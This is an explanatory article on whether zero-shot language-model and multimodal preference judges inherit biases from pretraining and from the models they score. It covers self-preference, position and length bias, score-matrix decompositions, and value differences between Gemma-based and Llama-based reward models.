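# Whether zero-shot preference judges inherit biases from pretraining and from the models they judge

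## What is a zero-shot preference judge, and what could it inherit?

A zero-shot preference judge is a language model, or a model that also reads images, asked to choose the best of several outputs without first seeing labeled examples of the task. Companies and researchers use these judges to rank chatbots, select training data, and score captions, pictures and videos, largely because human raters are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model) and reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with one another. But a judge has often been trained in much the same way as the models it scores. Its verdicts could reflect biases from that training, or its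 similarity to the model it is scoring, as well as which output is better.

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, two models answered a question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, along with a request for three ways this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, mostly repeated that the money supply would increase. Vicuna-13B, which the researchers had made by training LLaMA-13B further on conversations, described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 read both answers, wrote a short comparison and chose Vicuna's, a choice few readers would dispute. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B are the generators, their answers are the candidates, and GPT-4 is the judge.

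Judges of image captions work the same way. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models caption 4,500 images and then score every caption, including their own. For one photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who is not there. Most of the judges scored this caption below their own averages, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 1.000, the top of the scale, against an average of 0.761. That looks like favoritism, though the model may have misread the photograph the same way when captioning and when judging.

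### Asking for a verdict and reading it

A researcher can ask a judge to score one candidate, compare two or rank several. For scoring, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, they ask it to choose A, B or a tie. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), a benchmark for judges that read images, includes both formats and a third in which the judge ranks a whole batch from best to worst, without ties. Ten candidates make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so comparing every pair soon takes far more judgments than scoring each candidate once. But single scores can miss small differences, and they tend to shift when one judge model replaces another.

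There is also more than one way to read the judge's answer. The simplest is to take the score or letter it writes. The alternative is to use the probabilities behind that score or letter. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a judge puts probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on scores of 7, 8 and 9 for one candidate, and 0.90 and 0.10 on scores of 7 and 6 for another. If the judge writes its most probable score, the candidates tie at 7. Weighting each score by its probability gives 7.85 and 6.90.

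*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both readings against human preference labels and found the weighted one more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Its advantage shrinks when the judge explains itself before giving a score. When GPT-4o scored single answers on one benchmark, explaining first reduced the spread of the probabilities (their standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.103 to 0.039. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) offers a reason: the judge's written explanation has already determined the verdict, and the verdict token only records it.

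### Zero-shot does not mean label-free

The judges in these examples had no labeled examples of the task in their prompts, but they had already learned from a great many labels during training. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of their models' training in *Olmo 3*, where pretraining alone used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining and two much shorter stages of the same kind produced the base model. The team then tuned the base model on requests paired with good responses (instruction tuning), then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs.

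For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example responses for training and to rank the outputs of language models. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an output to predict whether people would prefer it. They then tuned the language model to produce outputs with high scores. Zheng and colleagues had this kind of training in mind when they proposed GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters.

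"Zero-shot" therefore means that the judge gets no labels for the task at hand, though it may have been trained on other labels. A few-shot judge gets a handful of worked judgments in its prompt.

The earlier labels don't always come from people, either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data for Olmo 3. In 125,000 pairs, the better response came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 open models. An Olmo 3 judge may therefore inherit some of Alibaba's and OpenAI's preferences.

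### Two possible inheritances

A judge's own training can bias its verdicts. For example, if its training texts or preference labels favored long lists, the judge may give extra credit to any candidate response with a long list, whoever wrote it.

A judge's bias can also arise from its resemblance to the generator, in which case it varies with the pairing of the two. Koyama and colleagues explain how this could happen. A generator tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability, usually measured by log-likelihood, the logarithm of that probability. (Text with a high average log-likelihood per token has low perplexity.) A judge with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, will also tend to assign that text a high log-likelihood, and a judge with a similar history may come close. If judges also give higher scores to high-likelihood text, as earlier studies suggest,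 they will favor generators that resemble them.

Self-preference is the extra favor a judge shows its own outputs, and family preference is the extra favor it shows the outputs of other models from its developer or lineage. Preference leakage is a judge's favor toward a model trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. A shared preference is one that most judges have but people do not.

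Biases inherited from pretraining and biases inherited from the judged models are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that favoritism may persist even when the judge's model family is kept out of the systems under test, because different developers train on overlapping text. In the extreme case where every model learned from the same text, every judge would resemble every generator, and favoritism caused by that resemblance would look just like a bias shared by all judges.

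### When favor counts as bias

A model that gives its own answers high scores may simply write good answers. The scores are biased only to the extent that they are higher than the answers' quality justifies. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines self-bias as a judge systematically scoring its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models, where a reliable independent judge, such as a human expert, decides what is equally good. This definition does not depend on motive, and *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) likewise points out that a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it. By this definition, the top score for the imaginary beekeeper is undeserved favor even if a repeated misreading explains it.

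Some biases don't depend on who wrote the candidate. A judge with position bias favors a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it judged whichever came first to be more detailed. A judge with length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, favors longer candidates even when they are no better. To test for this, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained lists, adding to each a rephrased copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

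Those figures are now old, but the biases persist. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports both position and length bias in judges that read images, with length bias the greater weakness. Length bias can also be mistaken for favoritism, since it helps whichever generator writes the most. Position bias is easier to neutralize because researchers can run each comparison in both orders and average the results, or declare a tie when the verdicts conflict.

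How a researcher reads a judge's verdict can inflate the measured position bias. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares two readings from the same small open models on the same pairs. One is the verdict in the judge's written response. The other is a forced reading, which takes the more probable of the two verdict tokens at the start of the response, whether or not the judge would have begun with either. Three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the candidates reversed the forced reading 89.7% of the time and the written verdict 47.5% of the time. In nearly every reversal of the forced reading, it had favored whichever candidate came first. Accuracy against the correct answers changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so a check on accuracy alone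 would usually have missed the problem. The result comes from one model family, with models of at most 8 billion parameters.

### The score matrix

To separate favoritism from quality, researchers often use a crossed design, in which every judge scores the outputs of every generator. The average scores then form a matrix with a row for each judge and a column for each generator. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, split each cell into four parts, which in slightly different notation are

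$$S_{jg} = \mu + a_j + b_g + \gamma_{jg}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean of the matrix. The judge effect $a_j$, or leniency, is how far judge $j$'s average score across all generators is above or below $\mu$. The generator effect $b_g$ is how far the average score of generator $g$'s outputs across all judges is above or below $\mu$. The judge-generator interaction $\gamma_{jg}$ is the remainder in each cell. To make the split unique, the judge effects must sum to zero, as must the generator effects and the interactions along every row and column.

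Self-preference and family preference appear in the interaction term, which some models of judging leave out. For example, *CyclicJudge* (2026), which aims to cancel each judge's average leniency, treats all interactions as noise. That may be reasonable for its purpose, but a study of favoritism needs to include the term.

In this invented example, models A and B both write texts and act as judges. Each figure is how often a judge picks a model's text over a human's.

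| | A's text | B's text | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Judge B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean of both judges | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If we set the people aside and read along the rows, judge A looks strongly biased, scoring its own text 0.20 higher than B's, and judge B looks neutral. In the four-part split, the overall mean is 0.60, and both judge effects are zero because each judge also averages 0.60. A's text averages 0.65 and B's 0.55, so the generator effects are +0.05 and −0.05. From these parts alone, we would expect judge A to give its own text 0.65 and judge B to give its own text 0.55. They give 0.70 and 0.60, which leaves an interaction of 0.05 in both cases. Each model's text scores higher with its own judge than with the other, but judge B's equal scores hide this because B's text has the lower average. With only two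 judges and two generators, the interaction has the same size in every cell, so it cannot show which judge is responsible. This is one reason real studies use larger panels and more careful estimators.

People pick the models' texts exactly half the time. By their standard, neither model writes better than a human or than the other model, so the judges' overall mean of 0.60 is 0.10 too high. This excess is a preference for the models' texts. Averaged across the two judges, it is 0.15 for A's text and 0.05 for B's. Without the last row of the table, it would have looked like evidence that the models write better than humans.

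This follows from the equation. If every judge adds the same amount to one generator's scores, that amount goes into the generator effect and the overall mean, which also contain real quality, and the interactions do not change. Adding more judges of the same kind will not expose the surplus either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that using several judges, reporting how well they agree and swapping the order of candidates address differences among judges, not biases they all share. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that judges may agree because they capture quality or because they have the same blind spots, and that the agreement figures look alike in both cases.

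An anchor, meaning a measure of quality independent of the judges, can expose a preference the judges share. It could be blind human ratings or an answer that someone can check. Human ratings are imperfect anchors, though. Awuni and colleagues asked people to compare 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models had written them, and the two raters whose work they kept agreed on only 266 pairs. A large sample averages out this kind of disagreement, but it doesn't remove a bias the raters share.

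## Why can a judge do well without labels for its task?

On difficult comparisons of images and of mixed text and images, the best judges choose the output people prefer about three times in four. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on four tasks with 1,000 pairs each. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table lists four of the judges and the percentage of each one's verdicts that matched the human label.

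| Judge | Images from text | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

The human annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time on the first three tasks, but the selection of pairs inflated that figure. Three annotators rated each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average rating near the middle of the scale, keeping about half. They had already dropped the pairs that were easy for machines, those on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine judge models agreed. The remaining pairs are easy for people and hard for judges, so the gap between them is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. In Awuni and colleagues'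 study, for example, the two raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) is the harder successor to a widely used text benchmark. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, according to *RewardEval*, which describes the same benchmark under another name. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)*, a collection of results from January 2026, lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.9 and CE-RM-4B, a small purpose-built reward model, at 76.3. For text-to-image generation, Wizwand's *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1% in May 2026, barely above Gemini 3 Pro. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better. Video looks harder, since the best reward model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) picked the best of four responses about videos 50.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random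 guessing.

Small differences between published accuracy figures mean little, because accuracy depends so much on how the judge is asked. GPT-4o's published accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers about images, is about 65%. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) reports 79.9% when GPT-4o scores each answer separately and the higher score is taken as its choice. With the same method, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision went from about 38% to 76.6%.

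A judge can also be strongly biased despite a respectable average accuracy. In the visual reasoning task, when one answer included a picture and the other was only text, GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time if the better answer had the picture and 38.9% of the time if it didn't. Every judge Hu and colleagues tested favored answers with pictures, though Gemini 3 Pro's gap was much smaller, at 17.9 points.

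The judges were also more accurate when the two outputs came from different generators. In text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7% on those pairs and 70.4% on pairs from a single generator. Hu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to larger differences in quality between generators. But a judge could also gain accuracy on pairs from different generators by recognizing the style of a strong one. That would not help when both outputs come from the same generator, so the 70.4% is better evidence that the judge can assess quality.

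### Labels from earlier training

The most obvious explanation for this accuracy is that the judge learned from preference labels for other tasks. Hu and colleagues compared several reward models with the untuned judges they were built from. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 57.8% of the time when judging edits to single images. EditReward, the same model trained further on human preferences between edits, was right 67.2% of the time. UnifiedReward, also built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was trained on a broader range of preferences. This raised accuracy from 50.4% to 59.8% on images generated from text, but only from 53.7% to 55.1% on text-only reasoning answers.

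Preference labels help, but they don't always carry over well to other tasks, and they may go out of date. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger and newer model that was simply prompted to judge, scored 64.1% on images generated from text, higher than every preference-trained reward model compared. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of those reward models had learned from the output of older image generators and struggled with newer images. On image edits, Qwen3-VL-32B scored within a point of EditReward.

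General ability evidently matters a lot, but this comparison cannot show how much of it comes from pretraining, because Qwen3-VL-32B was also tuned afterward.

### Judgments in ordinary text

Pretraining text contains many judgments, such as product reviews, corrected homework, rankings, and forum posts explaining why someone's answer is wrong. To predict how a review continues, a model has to learn something about what reviewers praise. This is a reasonable explanation of where a judge's standards come from, but it is hard to confirm. A direct test would be to train one base model on text that includes reviews and corrections and another on text without them, then compare the two as judges.

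Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They looked for judgments of correctness in a model's next-token probabilities. After each step of a worked solution to a mathematics problem, they inserted a plus sign for "correct" or a minus sign for "incorrect" and recorded the probability the model gave to that sign. The score for "the first error is at step $j$" combines the probability of a minus at step $j$ with the probabilities of a plus at every earlier step.

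Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model puts the probability of a plus at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 respectively. A first error at step 1 gets a score of 0.1. At step 2 it gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and at step 3 it gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. "No error" gets 0.216, so the first error is most likely at step 3.

This method did moderately well when used on one solution at a time. It scored 49.8 on the easiest of four problem sets and 26.6 on the hardest, on a 100-point measure that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The researchers then scored many solutions in one long prompt, so that each gave context for the next, and trained a copy of the model to find the error positions with the best joint score. This raised the results to 58.3 and 39.8 without any step labels. When picking the best of eight solutions, the trained model averaged 60.1% over three benchmarks, compared with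 60.0% to 60.8% for reward models trained on labels.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Gadetsky and colleagues state that its tuning included no labels for individual steps, but it may have taught the model about right and wrong answers in other ways. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that the ability to judge comes from pretraining, but it doesn't isolate pretraining as the cause.

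### Checking and producing

A judge may also do well because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If this is the main reason, a judge can be useful even when the model it judges is equally capable or more capable.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is believed to be hard in general, but checking a proposed route is easy. They trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of valid and invalid routes, and scored routes by how much the training had changed the probability the model gave them. On new networks, the scores distinguished valid from invalid routes 99.3% of the time. When asked to produce a route, the model never found a valid one, even for the networks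 in its training data.

This is possible because the score depends on a ratio. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion, the tenfold increase is easy to detect, but the model will almost never write that route. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a model can separate correct from incorrect answers by any fixed margin while its chance of producing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor.

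However, their model had been given labeled examples of the task, so the experiment shows that a model can check work it couldn't produce, but not that it can do so without labels. Some checking is also hard. Judging visual reasoning requires following the argument and examining the picture closely, and GPT-4o did little better than chance at it. The caption with the imaginary beekeeper is another example. If Gemini 2.5 Pro misread the photograph the same way when writing the caption and when checking it, checking had no advantage over writing.

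### A reward function inside a language model

A more ambitious explanation is that predicting text already teaches a model what to reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every model trained on next-token prediction contains a reward model, which they call an endogenous reward. They prove that it is equivalent to the reward that offline inverse reinforcement learning would find. That method takes recorded behavior, here human writing, and infers a reward that would make the behavior a sensible choice.

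The connection follows from the way language models compute probabilities. Let $s$ be the text so far and $a$ a possible next token. The model computes a number $f(s,a)$, called a logit, for each token, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{f(s,b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log \pi(a\mid s)=f(s,a)-V(s),$$

where $V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{f(s,b)}$.

Now imagine a writer who earns a reward $r(s,a)$ for each token and also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The theory of reinforcement learning gives this writer's best strategy: choose each token with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$ is the immediate reward plus the value of continuing from the longer text $s'$. The strategy has the same form as the language model, with $Q$ in place of $f$. Setting the two equal and solving for the reward gives

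$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)-V(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

For a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the token rewards add up. Each $V$ in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, and $V$ is zero at the end because there is nothing left to earn. The total is

$$R(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every candidate. This reward therefore ranks two complete responses to the same prompt in the same order as their log-likelihoods.

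That makes the claim a weaker explanation of good judging. The reward would lead a writer to produce text like the training data, but text can be typical of its source without being good. A common misconception may well be more probable than a correct answer that few people give. Total log-likelihood also falls with every token that is less than certain, which penalizes long responses. The inverse view may still be useful for training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses it to add a term to next-token training that links each prediction to the ones after it, and the paper's analysis suggests that the resulting rewards could make later preference training more robust.

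Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, had three Qwen3-VL models and GLM-4.1V-9B, an open model from another family, judge by log-likelihood, each choosing the response to which it assigned the higher probability. Their accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranged from 52.5% to 57.0%, not far above guessing. A prompted judge clearly uses something that simply comparing the responses' probabilities does not capture.

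Log-likelihood can still help choose among one generator's answers to a factual question, even where it fails on a broad set of preferences. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter generator wrote 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about images. The generator's most common answer was right 66.8% of the time. The answer to which a 2-billion-parameter model assigned the highest probability was right 76.0% of the time, because the generator was often confidently wrong.

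Part of the problem is that log-likelihood depends on wording. When the researchers edited captions without making them false or worse, the original had the higher log-likelihood 91% of the time.

Razin and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models that people train on preferences. They compared two ways of getting a score from the same language model:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

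The explicit version multiplies the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, a list of numbers $h_{x,y}$, by learned weights $u$. The implicit version measures how far training has moved the response's probability from its starting value under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, scaled by a fixed constant $\beta$. The researchers trained both versions on the same preference pairs. Across six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit version tended to lose accuracy when they paraphrased or translated the responses.

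Training the implicit version to prefer one response raises the probability of that response's tokens. A paraphrase uses other tokens, so its reward may stay the same or even fall. The explicit version scores responses using internal representations, which are often similar for sentences with similar meanings. The implicit version also tended to do worse on new examples of the kind it had trained on, though it could match or beat the explicit version on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Plain log-likelihood also scores a response by its exact tokens, though without comparing the result to a starting value.

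### Labels that agree with one another

If the model has useful knowledge that the probability of a response reflects poorly, another method may draw it out better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces one called Internal Coherence Maximization. The method starts with unlabeled examples, such as pairs of responses, and searches for a set of labels that has few logical contradictions and lets the model predict each label from the others. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

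Wen, Ankner and colleagues report in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, that this method was competitive with training on human labels in three tasks: spotting common misconceptions, checking answers to school mathematics, and judging which response is more helpful. They also used it to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the assistant outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. Because they started from a base model, earlier preference tuning cannot explain the result, which is the clearest evidence here that pretraining alone gives a judge much of what it needs.

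Labels can agree with one another and still be wrong. A model that always preferred the longer response would produce labels that are easy to predict from one another and free of contradiction. Gadetsky and colleagues found a simple version of this problem and had to add a correction, because their joint score could become very high when every solution in the prompt was labeled with the same error position, regardless of the real errors. Searching for coherent labels favors whichever distinction the model can most easily apply consistently, which may be quality or a bias from pretraining.

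### A scorer trained on altered facts

Li, Fan and colleagues drew on the knowledge inside a model in another way, by training a small scorer on its internal representations and leaving the model itself unchanged. They started with 70,000 human captions of web images and automatically made a worse version of each, most often by changing a color, number, size or spatial word. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other edits shuffled sentences or attached the end of another caption, and a minority of pairs used the caption of a different image. No person or model had to judge anything, and building 22,000 pairs took ten seconds on one processor core.

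A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers took these lists from one layer, averaged them over the response and multiplied the average by a set of weights, called a linear head. They trained the weights so that real captions scored above altered ones. The smallest head had 2,048 weights.

With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the head was right 72.4% of the time on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o's published score. On the original Multimodal RewardBench, the head scored 73.3% and GPT-4o scored 72.8% on the same pairs. The head's score there is also close to the 72% that *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) reported for the best judges of early 2025. On Multimodal RewardBench 2 the two were level, with the head at 59.9% and GPT-4o at 59.7%.

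The researchers did use labels to choose which layer to use. They compared layers by their accuracy on the labeled pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, so they do not count that benchmark as evidence that the head works on new data. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer beat the last layer by 5.8 points on the benchmark categories they used to compare heads. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, it beat the last layer by 2.1 points, 68.0% to 65.9%. The head would therefore have roughly matched GPT-4o there even if they had not used labels to choose the layer. The underlying models were also the Instruct versions, which had been tuned after pretraining.

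The 6.6 points also come from a test that favors the head. About 60% of VL-RewardBench concerns hallucination, or claims about things not in the image, and the head had trained on just that kind of error. It scored 81.0% on those pairs and 47.5% on the general ones, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-4o is also an old model to compare against. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, prompting the same Qwen3-VL model to judge gave 64.6%, 4.7 points better than the head. The head's advantage is that it uses less compute, since it needs one pass per response and generates no text.

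Even so, a head with a few thousand weights could not have learned to recognize fences and count horses from these pairs. The model could already do this, and training only determined which differences the head scored. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a head trained on 15,000 altered captions reached 57.4% to 58.4% accuracy on the comparison categories of Multimodal RewardBench. A head trained on 15,000 response pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset with preference labels from AI feedback, reached 54.4%. The altered captions were longer, so the first head was trained on more text. Training the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs raised accuracy to 61.3%.

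### What a comparison teaches

The choice of differences matters more than the benchmark scores suggest. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two heads on different subsets of the altered captions, and the heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on those same categories. But the heads differed by 6.4 points on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs and by 6.6 points in the other direction on its reasoning pairs.

Benchmark accuracy also poorly predicted how well a head chose among a generator's own outputs. The researchers retrained a head on one generator's outputs, which simple automatic checks had labeled correct or incorrect. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, but when it picked one of 16 captions, the share of picks that mentioned absent objects was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the generator's default captions. Hu and colleagues instead found a correlation above 0.8 between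 judges' benchmark accuracy and their usefulness in picking the best of eight outputs. Their seven judges were prompted models that ranged widely in ability, which may explain the difference. Among scorers of similar ability, the comparisons they were trained on may matter more.

There is a formula for what such training rewards. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of a response among the preferred examples and $q(y\mid x)$ its probability among the rejected ones. If preferred and rejected examples come independently from these two sources, and the scorer can take any form, the best possible score is

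$$s^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+C,$$

where $\beta$ is a scale and $C$ a constant. A real linear head can only approximate this, and pairing each caption with its own edit changes the formula somewhat. But it explains the main risk: anything more common among the preferred examples earns a higher score, whether or not it has to do with quality.

For example, if the rejected captions all come from other images, the scorer can succeed by matching topics. A model trained only on such pairs reached 99% accuracy on that task but scored slightly lower on Multimodal RewardBench than the untrained model's log-likelihood. Making the rejected caption by changing one word in the original avoids most of this problem, because author, style and length stay the same.

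It did not remove every shortcut. On the safety and bias pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter model's head scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model's head scored 18.7%. Length largely decided the result on those pairs, and the smaller model's head favored short responses while the larger model's head favored long ones.

The researchers also trained the head with human captions as the preferred examples and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The human captions may well have been more accurate, but they also differed in authorship, length and style, and the head learned those differences along with any difference in accuracy. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where models wrote both responses in every pair. In all four tests where it chose among a generator's captions, it picked captions that mentioned objects that weren't in the image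 more often than random choice did.

A head that learned to prefer a model's captions to altered copies of them scored 68.9%, so model-written text was not itself the problem. The head trained on human captions had learned to recognize a human author, and on this benchmark the responses it scored as more human were usually the worse ones, so its verdicts were wrong 64% of the time.

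## What do judges carry over from pretraining?

Two reward models trained on the same preference labels can score answers differently because they started as different language models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied two reward models from a single developer, one built from Google's Gemma 2 and the other from Meta's Llama 3.2. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

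The researchers found this through exhaustive token search. They submitted every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer and ranked the tokens by score. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of code. The search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, even ones the researchers didn't expect, but longer answers quickly become too numerous to try. Across ten reward models, the starting model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

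*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success", "skills" and "freedom", concern the pursuit of individual goals. Communion words, such as "love", "friends" and "family", concern relationships. Ten leading reward models, four built from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3, scored these words as responses to 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst.

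On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, which would not happen if each model gave certain words high scores regardless of the prompt. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. They were differences of degree, since the Llama-based models also scored "love" highly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models, compared with five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models.

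The results were less clear for a second set of lists, which covered five moral concepts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family of models ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a bias toward the words themselves than a value.

### Tracing the split to pretraining

The ten reward models came from several developers who used different training data, so comparing them cannot show where the split began. Christian and colleagues therefore tested the language models directly, recording the log-probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each of 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists as an answer. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split, including the reversal on negative prompts, and so did the pretrained versions. This is the study's best evidence that the split dates from pretraining, though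 it doesn't identify the texts responsible.

Word lists could miss larger differences, so the researchers also compared the two models on all 85,517 tokens in both vocabularies. For this they treated the difference between the models as a reward. Suppose a developer starts with model $\pi_1$ and trains it to earn a reward $r$, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_1$. The ideal result is a model $\pi_2$ with

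$$\pi_2(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log ratio alone determines the ranking. This is the implicit reward that Razin and colleagues studied, except that here neither model was trained from the other. The formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through training.

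The raw log ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose a stray fragment of code has a probability of $10^{-15}$ in one model and $10^{-9}$ in the other. Its log ratio is 13.8, although neither model would ever write it. A word whose probability is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other has a log ratio of only 1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. With $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities under $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the score is

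$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p).$$

The word now scores 0.44 and the fragment almost zero. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they used the same prompt format as in training, the weighted score put all ten words at the top of the list.

For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token and "Love" was the second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

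### Training on the same preferences

Preference training might still erase the difference. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical data and settings for both. One pair was trained on about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork collection. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps and ranked the agency and communion words again.

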